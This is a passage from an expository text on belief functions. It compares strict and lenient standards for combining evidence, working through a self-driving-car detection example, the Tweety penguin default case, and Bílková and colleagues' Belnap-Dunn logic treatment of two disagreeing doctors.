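If we choose intersections and accept every non-empty set, the model reproduces Dempster's rule exactly for simple support functions. A stricter standard accepts only sets that no available argument contradicts.

The paper illustrates the two standards with two cars that detect the same object. The evidence supports "it is moving" with weight 0.9, "it is a motorbike" with 0.75 and "it is a pedestrian" with 0.45, perhaps because the sensors have picked up a rider without a helmet. A self-driving car uses the lenient standard because it must not overlook a pedestrian. With intersections, its belief in "pedestrian" is 0.17 and its belief in "moving" is 0.90. (The paper's figures are slightly lower because of rounding.) A car that only warns its driver uses the strict standard to avoid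 false alarms. Its belief in "moving" is also 0.90, but its belief in "pedestrian" is 0.

Pinto Prieto and colleagues consider this reasonable because the evidence for a motorbike is stronger. But the strict standard also gives "motorbike" a belief of 0, since the evidence for a pedestrian contradicts it. With the compromise in the second step, the car believes "motorbike or pedestrian" to degree 0.71 without favoring either. Under the strict standard, any contradiction counts, regardless of its strength, so one weak report is enough to block a strong one.

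For Tweety, whose two defaults contradict each other outright, the strict standard accepts only the whole frame, so both beliefs are 0. The lenient standard gives either Dempster's 0.31 and 0.66 or Yager's 0.045 and 0.095, depending on the choice in the second step. The model separates how cautious an agent is from how strong its evidence is, which is useful for the two cars, but the penguin example needs a different method.

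In *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic*, Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2022) replace classical logic with Belnap–Dunn logic, in which a source may have told us that a statement is true, that it is false, both, or neither. A contradiction is then a possible state of our information, so mass can go to "meningitis and not meningitis" instead of the empty set, and Dempster's rule has no conflict to remove.

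In Bílková and colleagues' version of the doctors example, each doctor gives 0.9 to a leading diagnosis and 0.1 to the disease both think unlikely. If each diagnosis also counts against the other two, the combined support is 0.9 for each leading diagnosis and 0.19 for the unlikely disease, with 0.99 against the unlikely disease. The masses also show that the conflict is over the leading diagnoses, since support for and against each of them overlaps to degree 0.9. Bílková and colleagues suggest using such figures to direct an inquiry. If the support for and against a statement adds up to less than 1, we should investigate further, and if it adds up to more than 1, something in the investigation so far was faulty.

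This describes two doctors who disagree better than any single set of beliefs about the patient does. It also represents the conflict between defaults accurately, but we can never withdraw the conclusion that a penguin flies. Once contradictions are allowed to stand, a new report can't lower the support for anything. "Tweety flies" keeps its support of 0.9 after we learn that Tweety is a penguin, "Tweety does not fly" gets 0.95, and the conjunction of the two gets 0.855. If we define plausibility as 1 minus the support for the negation, "Tweety flies" has a belief of 0.9 and a plausibility of 0.05.
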